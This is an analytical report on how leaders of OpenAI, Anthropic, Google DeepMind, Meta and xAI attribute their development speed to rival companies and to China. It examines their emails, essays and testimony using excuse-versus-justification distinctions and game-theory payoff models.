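# How AI Company Leaders Blame Competitors and China for Their Own Speed

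## What does it mean to blame a rival for your own speed?

Leaders of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for years that the technology could do great harm, while continuing to build it quickly. When people ask them why, they often point to a rival company or to China. This report calls a statement an attribution when it names another party as the cause of the speaker's own speed. Attributions matter for policy because a government that believes them will look for ways to restrain the rivals, but will otherwise scrutinize the speaker more closely.

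The speakers here run, or have run, five frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 and makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, which owns Facebook. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later founded xAI. xAI merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in early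 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

### The parts of an attribution

A leader who fully blames a rival for their own speed expresses a wish ("I would prefer to go slower"), names an obstacle ("X prevents me") and makes a prediction ("if I slowed, X would take my place"). Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

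Outsiders cannot inspect the wish. They can only watch what the speaker does when going slower is cheap.

No rival can literally stop a company from slowing down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading AI startups could in theory do so at any time. They are discouraged by competition, planned share listings and a White House that does not want to lose the American edge over China. So when a company leader says a rival "prevents" a slowdown, it means that slowing down would hurt the company, and the listener is entitled to ask how much. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledge that no single laboratory can realistically ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure",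 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The prediction depends on the speaker's lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present level, and on whether the follower progresses independently of the leader. If the follower learns from what the leader releases, or raises money because of the leader's success, then slowing the leader also slows the follower. Amodei (2026) grants part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

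Not every leader makes this claim. In September 2026, when several others called for a slower pace across the industry, Zuckerberg declined to join them. He wrote that every lab has "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). This directly contradicts the claim that "X prevents me", and Zuckerberg competes in the same market as the leaders who make it.

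### Four versions

The argument changes with the kind of rival X is. In one version, X is a worse actor who would get there first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reduces this version to "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" may be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China. It holds only if the speaker is safer than the rival, so when two companies each use it about the other, at least one of them is wrong.

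In another version of the argument, the speaker must lead in order to influence safety, even if no rival is a bad actor. Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top", competition that pushes companies to adopt better safety practices. In his example, Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice, or other good practice, made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in it. Amodei says that this works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for the others. The argument therefore supports more speed if a company loses much of its influence by falling behind than if it loses only a little.

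Another argument is that a company can't survive commercially if it slows down, because it will lose its customers and investors. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes this pressure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and the likely market reaction discouraged them from slowing down even if they sincerely wanted to. But Altman said that same weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, so a leader can resist at least some of this pressure. A leader comes close to having no choice only if slowing down would put the company out of business, which is much worse than earning less.

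In the last version, the winner would be an authoritarian state, nearly always China. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

These versions call for different remedies, so whether a speaker supports the matching remedy can help show whether he means the version he uses. A binding agreement among the American companies would remove most of the commercial worry, but it would not address the worry about China. That would require either an international agreement or export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. A company that wants to lead only for influence would lose little from a slowdown that kept everyone in the same order.

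### Excuse and justification

Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers distinguish between excuses and justifications when someone answers a charge. A driver who speeds because a hijacker is holding a gun has an excuse, since speeding was bad but the driver had no real choice. An ambulance driver who speeds has a justification, because speeding was the right thing to do. The first driver would slow down if the hijacker were gone, while the ambulance driver would still speed.

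An AI company's leader can defend the company's speed with an excuse or a justification. "We would go slower if we could" is an excuse, and it should no longer apply once the obstacle is gone. "It is better that we get there quickly" is a justification, and it would still apply if every rival disappeared. Wanting to go slower is consistent only with the excuse. Commercial survival naturally serves as an excuse, and leading for the sake of influence as a justification. Appeals to a worse actor or an authoritarian state can serve as either, which is one reason they are so useful in argument.

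Leaders move between excuse and justification, sometimes within a sentence. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which offers an excuse and then a justification. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first involves a rival, and the other two would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so his argument depends heavily on a belief about safety and correspondingly less on China. The passage is about stopping altogether, though, and he argues for slowing down in the same essay.

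Hassabis did something similar when he explained why he had not signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. His excuse was that a pause was no use unless the whole world joined, including China. But he also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving and anyone could then exploit them. This second reason would apply even if every country joined.

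A speaker can honestly hold both views. But in a debate, a speaker whose excuse fails can switch to the justification without appearing to change position. Altman has rejected competition as a justification for recklessness, at least in words. Huamani reported that he wrote on X that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This leaves open whether competition might still excuse it.

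### The prisoner's dilemma

The most rigorous form of the excuse comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) recounts that two mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, developed the game at the research organisation RAND in 1950. Martin thinks the AI companies see their own position this way, and Amodei has used the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" himself.

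Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A gets an extra point by racing either way, so it races. B does the same for the same reason, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Neither can fix this alone, because the first to slow drops from 2 to 1. If a leader really faces these payoffs, the excuse is a good answer to any demand for unilateral restraint, meaning slowing without waiting for rivals.

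The same table also implies that a leader caught in this game should accept an enforceable mutual slowdown. The slowdown removes the two cells in which one company races alone, leaving a choice between slowing together for 3 points and racing together for 2. The leader should also want real enforcement, which need not be drastic. Any penalty above one point on whoever races makes slowing the better choice whatever the other company does.

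Repeated play can sometimes deter cheating as a penalty would. Suppose both companies slow down until one of them cheats, and both race in every round after that. The cheater gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If p is the chance that another round follows, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so cheating brings no expected net gain once p reaches one half. Abraham and colleagues analyze a richer model of this kind, in which the game ends when someone builds artificial general intelligence, a system that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The closer the players think that moment is, the less they have to fear from future retaliation. Deterrence also requires that the players can detect cheating.

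The real race may not have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In the single-round version of the RAND model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to arrive gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2. When c is 1, each country is better off accelerating whatever the other does. When c is 3, each prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it, so each needs assurance that the other will.

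*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same two possibilities from the probability of catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth W, catastrophe is a loss of D, and a mutual pause is worth nothing. A company that races alone gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so racing alone is worse than pausing once q exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Amodei and Musk have both given figures of 10% or more. If they believe those figures, and if they think catastrophe is much more than nine times as bad as winning is good, neither should want to break a mutual pause that he could verify. Their remaining reason for not slowing down would be that they can't be sure their rivals will, which is an objection about inspection.

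The contrasting case is a leader who gets more from mutual racing than from mutual slowing. Swap two of the payoffs in the first table:

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this Deadlock. A races whatever B does, so from outside it looks like a company in a prisoner's dilemma, and its leader can give the same speech about being unable to slow down alone. But an enforceable mutual slowdown would lower A's payoff from 3 to 2, so its leader would refuse it. Deadlock can't occur in the RAND model, because mutual restraint there always beats mutual racing by c. In the LessWrong essay, the side that expects to win can be in Deadlock even if its opponent is not, provided the risk of catastrophe is low enough. A front-runner's claim to be in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs more checking than a straggler's.

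A leader's refusal to join a coordinated slowdown proves little on its own, because the leader may doubt the enforcement or dislike the terms. Zuckerberg rejected one, arguing that market forces already push companies to make their models safe, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). He may be wrong about the market, but he was not blaming a rival. It is harder to defend a leader who says that only a rival prevents a slowdown and then turns down a workable agreement that would bind that rival.

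### Four questions for the record

The claim is true only if the rival exists, is close behind, and would probably keep going if the speaker slowed down. Readers can check much of this, particularly for China.

A leader who blames rivals may do so inconsistently, naming one rival to a Senate committee and another to investors, or saying that slowing down is impossible and then slowing down. Circumstances change, so a change in a leader's story shouldn't count against them until the reason for it is known.

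Blaming a rival may serve the speaker's interests. Psychologists have found that people tend to credit themselves for good outcomes and blame circumstances for bad ones, and AI executives also have money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A claim that profits the speaker can still be true, but it needs better support than the speaker's word.

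One test of a leader who blames a rival is whether the leader has proposed slowing down to that rival. Someone stuck in a prisoner's dilemma wants an agreement, and only the other player can agree to it. A leader risks very little by telling Congress or a podcast host that a competitor makes restraint impossible. If the leader instead asks the competitor to slow down too, on stated terms, the competitor might say yes, and the leader would then be expected to slow down.

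## Which rival companies have the leaders blamed?

Leaders at all five frontier developers have cited other AI companies to explain why they build AI or why they build it fast. Altman and Musk named Google in private emails that a lawsuit later made public. Others have referred only to "other labs", leaving journalists to infer which ones.

### OpenAI and Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces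 both messages from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

This reasoning has a gap, because somebody may be able to slow AI down even if nobody can stop it. If AI would have arrived in 2040 without OpenAI but arrives in 2030 with it, Altman would be right that it was going to happen anyway, but his project would still have left the world ten fewer years to prepare. He also didn't explain in that email why Google would be the wrong company to build it first.

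Altman gave Musk a reason a month later, on 24 June. He wrote that the project should aim to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people held the technology seemed the safest. Musk replied "Agree on all". Altman also wanted safety to be a top requirement, but he advised waiting until the project was going before he released a letter on regulation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes these emails.

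Musk has since told the story more dramatically. He testified in April 2026 that he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page thought that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for minding. Musk told the court that this insult is "the reason OpenAI exists," Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reported. He added that an open-source nonprofit would be the opposite of Google, which he said had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time. Evidence submitted before the trial indicated that Musk and Altman wanted to improve on profit-driven companies such as Google and Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

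These are two separate complaints. If Page was indifferent, as alleged, Google would be a worse company to develop AI than OpenAI, but its dominance would be a problem whatever his attitude. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, describes the concern about dominance in Time, writing that the founders concluded that many competing AI systems, each checking the others, would be safer. Musk testified as a plaintiff accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, so the story of a nonprofit founded to oppose Google helped his case. The 2015 emails are better evidence because he and Altman wrote them years before the dispute.

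Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in an interview summarized by Fortune, Hassabis discussed how that sale inspired Musk and Altman to join forces. So the two sides agree about what prompted OpenAI's founding, whatever they think of Musk's fears.

### Matching Google's money

OpenAI's leaders cited rivals when they proposed more funding and higher pay. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk wanted a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. On launch day, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers"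 to OpenAI's new staff, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that the founding team was first offered $175,000 each and got a $100,000 raise the day after the launch.

In February 2016 Musk told the team that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and he wanted "a high sense of urgency". Three days later, in an exchange about salaries, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind win would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Digitpatrox, Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in those years.

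Musk also told the team that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is sensible advice for a single company, but it has a bad effect when everyone follows it. Suppose two companies each believe the other is going 10% faster than it really is, and each speeds up only to keep up. Both are now 10% faster, so both estimates rise again. After seven rounds, they are going nearly twice as fast as when they started.

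In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and leading scientist, estimated that Google Brain, then Google's other AI laboratory, had around 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would still have been about a twentieth of Google Brain's supply.

But the same email set a more ambitious goal, to "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Sutskever thought that one chip under discussion could bring OpenAI almost level with Google on computing power, and that exclusive access to the designs of Cerebras, a chip startup, could put it far ahead of everyone. Matching Google would have been enough to keep Google from controlling AI alone, while an overwhelming advantage would have put OpenAI in the position its founders didn't trust Google to hold.

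Sutskever and Brockman noticed a version of this problem two months later, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control of it, although he said this would change quickly. On 20 September they wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI [artificial general intelligence] dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk broke off the discussions the same day.

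OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to defend itself by showing that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company. It also released his warning of 31 January 2018 that, without "immediate and dramatic action", OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that they had to change trajectory, and proposed growing the staff from 100 at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. In the same message, he wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race to build safe AI.

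Musk resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in February 2018. In an email that December, he told his former colleagues that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically, and told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". He added that humanity's future was, unfortunately, "in the hands of Demis". OpenAI's version of the email omits the name, but the trial exhibit listed by The Tech Emails Files includes it. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new arm that could take investors' money but capped their profits.

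Altman and Musk expressed the same fear of Google to each other, so they were not inventing it for the public. In the emails, the founders rarely express any wish to go slower. They wanted to reach AGI before Google did, or at least to stop Google from reaching it alone, and they wanted the money and chips to do so. In the terms of the earlier distinction, they offered a justification for speed and hardly ever an excuse. Brockman's remark about everyone dying is an exception, though it came with a plan to grow ninefold in two years.

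### Musk and OpenAI

Five years after leaving OpenAI, Musk made a similar argument for his own company, this time with OpenAI as the rival. He launched xAI in July 2023 with a long audio talk on Twitter, described in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023). Musk said AGI seemed to be coming, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome. He also didn't want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI", and said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

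Musk didn't name the company that might dominate, but his quarrel with OpenAI was well known. He had texted Altman that he "was disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation" and called it a "bait and switch". According to Fortune (2023), Kyle Kosic, one of xAI's first employees, had come from OpenAI and told listeners that the biggest danger of AI was monopolization. Most of xAI's 12 founding staff had worked at Google or DeepMind. It is reasonable to conclude that Musk had OpenAI in mind, but the evidence is less direct than Altman's email about Google.

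The argument that a company must compete to prevent a monopoly is easier to make than the argument that it must beat a worse actor, because even a company no safer than its dominant rival reduces that rival's market share. But the monopoly argument also weakens sooner, since a fifth strong company does much less to limit a monopoly than a second. And if the leading companies ever want to agree on a slower pace, every newcomer is one more company that has to agree.

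Musk described his choice again at Y Combinator's AI Startup School on 17 June 2025 (date from Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI*, 2025), this time without mentioning a rival. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". He then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and said he would "rather be a participant", as quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Works Closely With xAI*.

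Musk's statement includes a wish to go slower, which the 2015 emails did not. The rest repeats the reasoning Altman sent him ten years earlier and has the same gap. AI may well be happening with or without Musk, but that doesn't mean it will happen equally fast either way.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic's founding argument is that a careful company near the frontier can make the others more careful. Amodei and his co-founders came from OpenAI, but in his November 2026 essay explaining this reasoning, he doesn't name OpenAI or any other company as the one that made Anthropic necessary. He reasons that many parties can build powerful AI and that the size of the risk depends on how they build it, so he thinks it is worth being one of them.

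Amodei lists several ways Anthropic could start what he calls a race to the top. It can publish safety techniques for other companies to adopt. It can attract talented people by behaving responsibly, which pushes competitors to do the same. It can also publish detailed analyses of the risks to help the public oversee the industry. He says he does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which rules out the simplest form of the worse-actor argument about other companies.

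Under this argument, a company must still move fast because the leading company has the most influence, and Amodei acknowledges that leading also speeds up everyone else. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes.

He claims that the industry is less dangerous than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. This is true only if the company reduces the danger by more than its extra speed increases it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and Anthropic's example cut it to 15%. If the faster pace also left everyone less time for safety research, and this raised the risk by a third, the chance would be back at 20%. These numbers are made up. Nobody has measured the real ones, which determine whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk.

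Amodei's evidence is mostly about the first half. He says that the messages from Anthropic's new recruits got competitors interested in its good practices "almost without fail", and he was in a good position to see this. His evidence doesn't show how much safer the competitors became, or by how many months Anthropic shortened the race. He also says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and he thinks the record validates the strategy.

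Altman's emails show what he was thinking before OpenAI existed, whereas Amodei gave his explanation in 2026, five years after Anthropic was founded. People tend to make their reasons sound neater in hindsight. Still, Amodei volunteered the strongest objection to his own strategy, which he would have left out of a purely promotional account.

### Google DeepMind

Hassabis, whom Musk feared, also says he did not want a race. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said he had been worrying about one for ten to fifteen years. Ideally, he said, scientists would have built AGI in a research facility "perhaps like a CERN", the physics laboratory that many European countries run together. They would have criticized each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next.

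AGI would then have come "maybe 10 years later". Hassabis thinks the public would not have had to wait that long for the benefits, because researchers could have used parts of the work for specialized purposes along the way. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which it gave to scientists for free. Very few leaders have said how long a delay they would have preferred.

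Hassabis said chatbots turned AI into an important commercial technology that companies could improve with engineering and money. He was surprised by how well AI systems could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in the world. He said the result is probably "the most ferocious competitive environment" there has ever been, at least in technology. He described the race between companies as "pretty life or death for them" and said there was a second race between the United States and China. He also called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma.

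Hassabis didn't name a rival, and he partly blames a scientific surprise. But the chatbot that changed the market was OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, which caught Google off guard after the company had led AI research for years (Fortune, 2025). Reuters has reported that Hassabis resisted some efforts that could have earned Alphabet more revenue or improved its competitive position, which is some independent evidence that he wanted to go slower. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business.

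Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, shows no sign of the same regret. ChatGPT helped bring him back from retirement, and in February 2025 he wrote to the staff working on Gemini that "Competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". According to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*, he thought Google had all the ingredients to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended coming into the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity. Fortune quoted him complaining that some people worked fewer than 60 hours and that the few who did the bare minimum were demoralizing everyone else.

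Brin pressed for speed again in April 2026, as Anthropic moved ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. He told hundreds of employees at a town hall that Google DeepMind had to move faster, according to people familiar with his remarks cited in *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*, a Reuters report carried by CTech. This time he had more specific rivals in mind, and wanted key staff to close the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI. He also steered resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The same month, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders were anxious about losing ground to Anthropic and others in coding tools.

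Hassabis treats competition from OpenAI and Anthropic as a misfortune that somebody should fix, while Brin used it to get more work out of the staff. Brin no longer holds an executive position, so he doesn't speak for Google as its chief executive does, but he has a co-founder's influence over it. Their comments show that Google's leaders felt pressure from the two rivals, but not whether they would slow down if that pressure stopped.

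### Meta and the cost of being late

Zuckerberg makes a more businesslike case, that building too slowly is riskier than overspending. In September 2025 the journalist Alex Heath interviewed him for the podcast *Access*. Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to data centres and other American infrastructure through 2028, and Zuckerberg granted that AI investment might be a bubble. He said "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk of being late was higher. If a company builds for superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans) in five years and it is possible in three, the company will be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports the remarks.

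His argument is a comparison of two mistakes, and it is easy to write down. Suppose superintelligence arrives either in three years, with probability p, or in five. If Meta builds for three and it takes five, Meta wastes M. If Meta builds for five and it takes three, Meta loses L by being late. Building early is the better bet when

pL > (1 − p)M.

If M is $200 billion and the two dates are equally likely, Meta should build early as long as being late would cost it more than $200 billion. If the early date has only a 10% chance, being late would have to cost more than $1.8 trillion. Meta is large enough that even the second figure is conceivable, but the case for hurrying depends on how soon Zuckerberg expects superintelligence and how much he thinks Meta would lose by being late.

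He didn't blame a rival in this passage. But L depends on rivals, because a company can be badly out of position only if another company is in a better one. If every company built for a five-year timeline, Meta would lose some income from the delay but wouldn't fall behind. The probability p also depends on the companies, because when several of them spend hundreds of billions of dollars to be ready in three years, they make it more likely that the technology arrives by then.

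The calculation also leaves out any harm that superintelligence might do to other people, so Meta's shareholders can use it to decide how fast to build, but nobody can use it to judge whether that speed is safe. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta's survival doesn't depend on the success of AI, unlike that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which faced what he called an "open question" about how long they could keep raising money. This is a considerable concession, because Hassabis had described the race as life or death for the companies.

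Eleven months later Zuckerberg referred to rivals, though still not by name. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, so "if those labs lead" the balance of power will favour institutions over individuals. He wanted Meta's principles to lead instead. He also said he didn't understand why anyone who believed that AI would eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, "would rush to build that future".

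*Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) interprets Zuckerberg's criticism of concentrated power as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) more cautiously wrote of "what could be a veiled reference" to Meta's rivals. The Inquirer's reading is safer, but few other companies seem to fit the description.

Zuckerberg's argument also closely resembles the one OpenAI was founded on. His essay proposes a philosophy based on "individual empowerment", a phrase Altman used in June 2015, when Facebook was one of the companies OpenAI's founders hoped to outdo. By 2026 Zuckerberg was using their argument, quite possibly against OpenAI.

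### Who blames whom

| Speaker | Occasion | Rival | What the speaker wanted to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, OpenAI | Email to Musk, May 2015 | Google | Google building AI first |
| Musk, OpenAI | Emails, 2016 to 2018 | DeepMind and Google; Hassabis by name | One company or person controlling AI |
| Musk, xAI | Launch talk, July 2023 | "One company", probably OpenAI | A single dominant company |
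| Brin, Google | Memo of February 2025; town hall of April 2026 | Competitors in general, then Anthropic and OpenAI | Google losing the race |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Podcast, September 2025 | None named | Meta being late |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Stanford conversation, published June 2026 | None named; chatbots and competition in general | A race to the bottom on safety |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Essay, August 2026 | "Most other labs" | Institutions gaining power over individuals |
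| Amodei, Anthropic | Essay, November 2026 | Other companies in general | A race to the bottom on safety |

The leaders have blamed one another's companies in a circle. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google would not be alone at the front. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, on the theory that the industry needed a more careful example, and Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI and prevent a monopoly. Meanwhile, ChatGPT alarmed Google, and Brin told its staff to work harder. By 2026 he was trying to catch both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google was speeding up partly because of the company that was supposed to restrain it.

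Some links in this circle of blame are stronger than others. Altman's email about Google is explicit, and the reporting on Brin is fairly specific. The link from OpenAI to Anthropic rests on who the founders were and on a general argument about the industry, since Amodei doesn't accuse his former employer of anything in his essay. DeepMind's founding doesn't fit the pattern, because the plan Hassabis recalls pitching to investors in 2010 didn't involve a competitor. The plan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

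These leaders may all be telling the truth about the pressure they feel. Google was far ahead of OpenAI in 2015, and Anthropic was ahead of Google in coding in 2026. But the prediction that the rival would go just as fast without them is doubtful. Google's urgency after 2022 was partly a response to OpenAI, so OpenAI's leaders had helped cause the hurry they later saw at Google.

OpenAI's founders succeeded if we judge them by one of their worries, that a single company would control AI. Five companies are now at or near the frontier, which is what Musk and Altman said they wanted. But Hassabis now blames competition among several companies for the loss of the slower, more careful route to AGI that he says he would have chosen.

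## How have the leaders used China as a reason?

China is a more durable excuse than a rival company, because Congress can pass a law that binds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic equally but can't regulate a laboratory in Hangzhou. Leaders who blame China are usually asking the American government for something. Their requests have included power lines, a favourable reading of copyright law, a ban on selling chips to China and compulsory safety tests for American models.

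Most versions of the argument share four premises:

- The country that leads in AI will gain great military and economic power.
- An authoritarian government would use that power to repress its own people or dominate others.
- China is close enough to take the lead.
- China would keep going if the United States slowed down.

Someone who accepts all four claims can conclude that American companies must not slow down. But one can still conclude that the government should hold China back, for instance by refusing to sell it chips, without knowing whether China would keep going.

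### Altman's two futures

In July 2024 The Washington Post published an article by Altman called "Who will control the future of AI?". The day before, he had told Axios (2024) that the democratic world needed to win and that governments weren't taking the matter seriously enough.

Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He said that America was ahead, but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it, and that China had said it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. If such governments got ahead, he expected them to develop new tools for spying and cyberattacks and to force companies to hand over user data.

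He asked for better security against hackers who might steal training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), many more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted new international norms, perhaps overseen by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Of these, only the data centres and power plants would clearly speed up American AI. Better security protects a lead whether development is fast or slow, and international norms might slow everyone down. Altman wrote that agreeing on norms would require an ongoing dialogue with China. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that there are only two futures, because a future in which both countries accepted the same rules would be a third.

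He did not say he wanted to go slower. In the terms used earlier, the article justifies American speed rather than excusing it.

### Copyright and state laws

OpenAI's requests became much more specific on 13 March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, warned that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was determined to overtake America by 2030. His main new evidence was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He granted that R1 could at best match several American models, but thought it showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

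Lehane said China had four advantages. It could gather money, energy and talent quickly, and it could press countries that needed its infrastructure funds to adopt its AI. It also benefited because American states were proposing rules that they could enforce more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and because some democracies did not clearly allow companies to train AI on copyrighted works.

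The copyright argument is that more data makes better models, and Chinese developers will train on copyrighted material whatever the law says. American companies can use the same material only if training on it counts as fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. If they lose fair use while China keeps its access, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

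The argument is weakest on access. A company that can't claim fair use can still buy a licence, so for many works the law affects the price of the data rather than whether the company can get it. Licensing might be prohibitively expensive for works with millions of scattered owners, and some owners would refuse to sell. But OpenAI would then need to show that going without those works would be enough to lose the race, and Lehane asserts this in his letter without any estimate. Two months later, Senator Brian Schatz told industry witnesses that "we got to pay people for their knowledge".

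Lehane counted 781 state AI bills proposed that year. He wanted the federal government to override state rules on the security of frontier models and offer companies a voluntary partnership instead.

Lehane was making two arguments. The first is that fifty sets of rules are worse than one. That would be true even if China didn't exist, and a single strict federal law would solve that problem. The second is that rules bind American companies more than Chinese ones. This applies to federal rules as much as to state ones, so taken seriously, it is an argument against regulating American AI at all, which is more than OpenAI asked for. Lehane needed China mainly to explain why the federal scheme should be voluntary.

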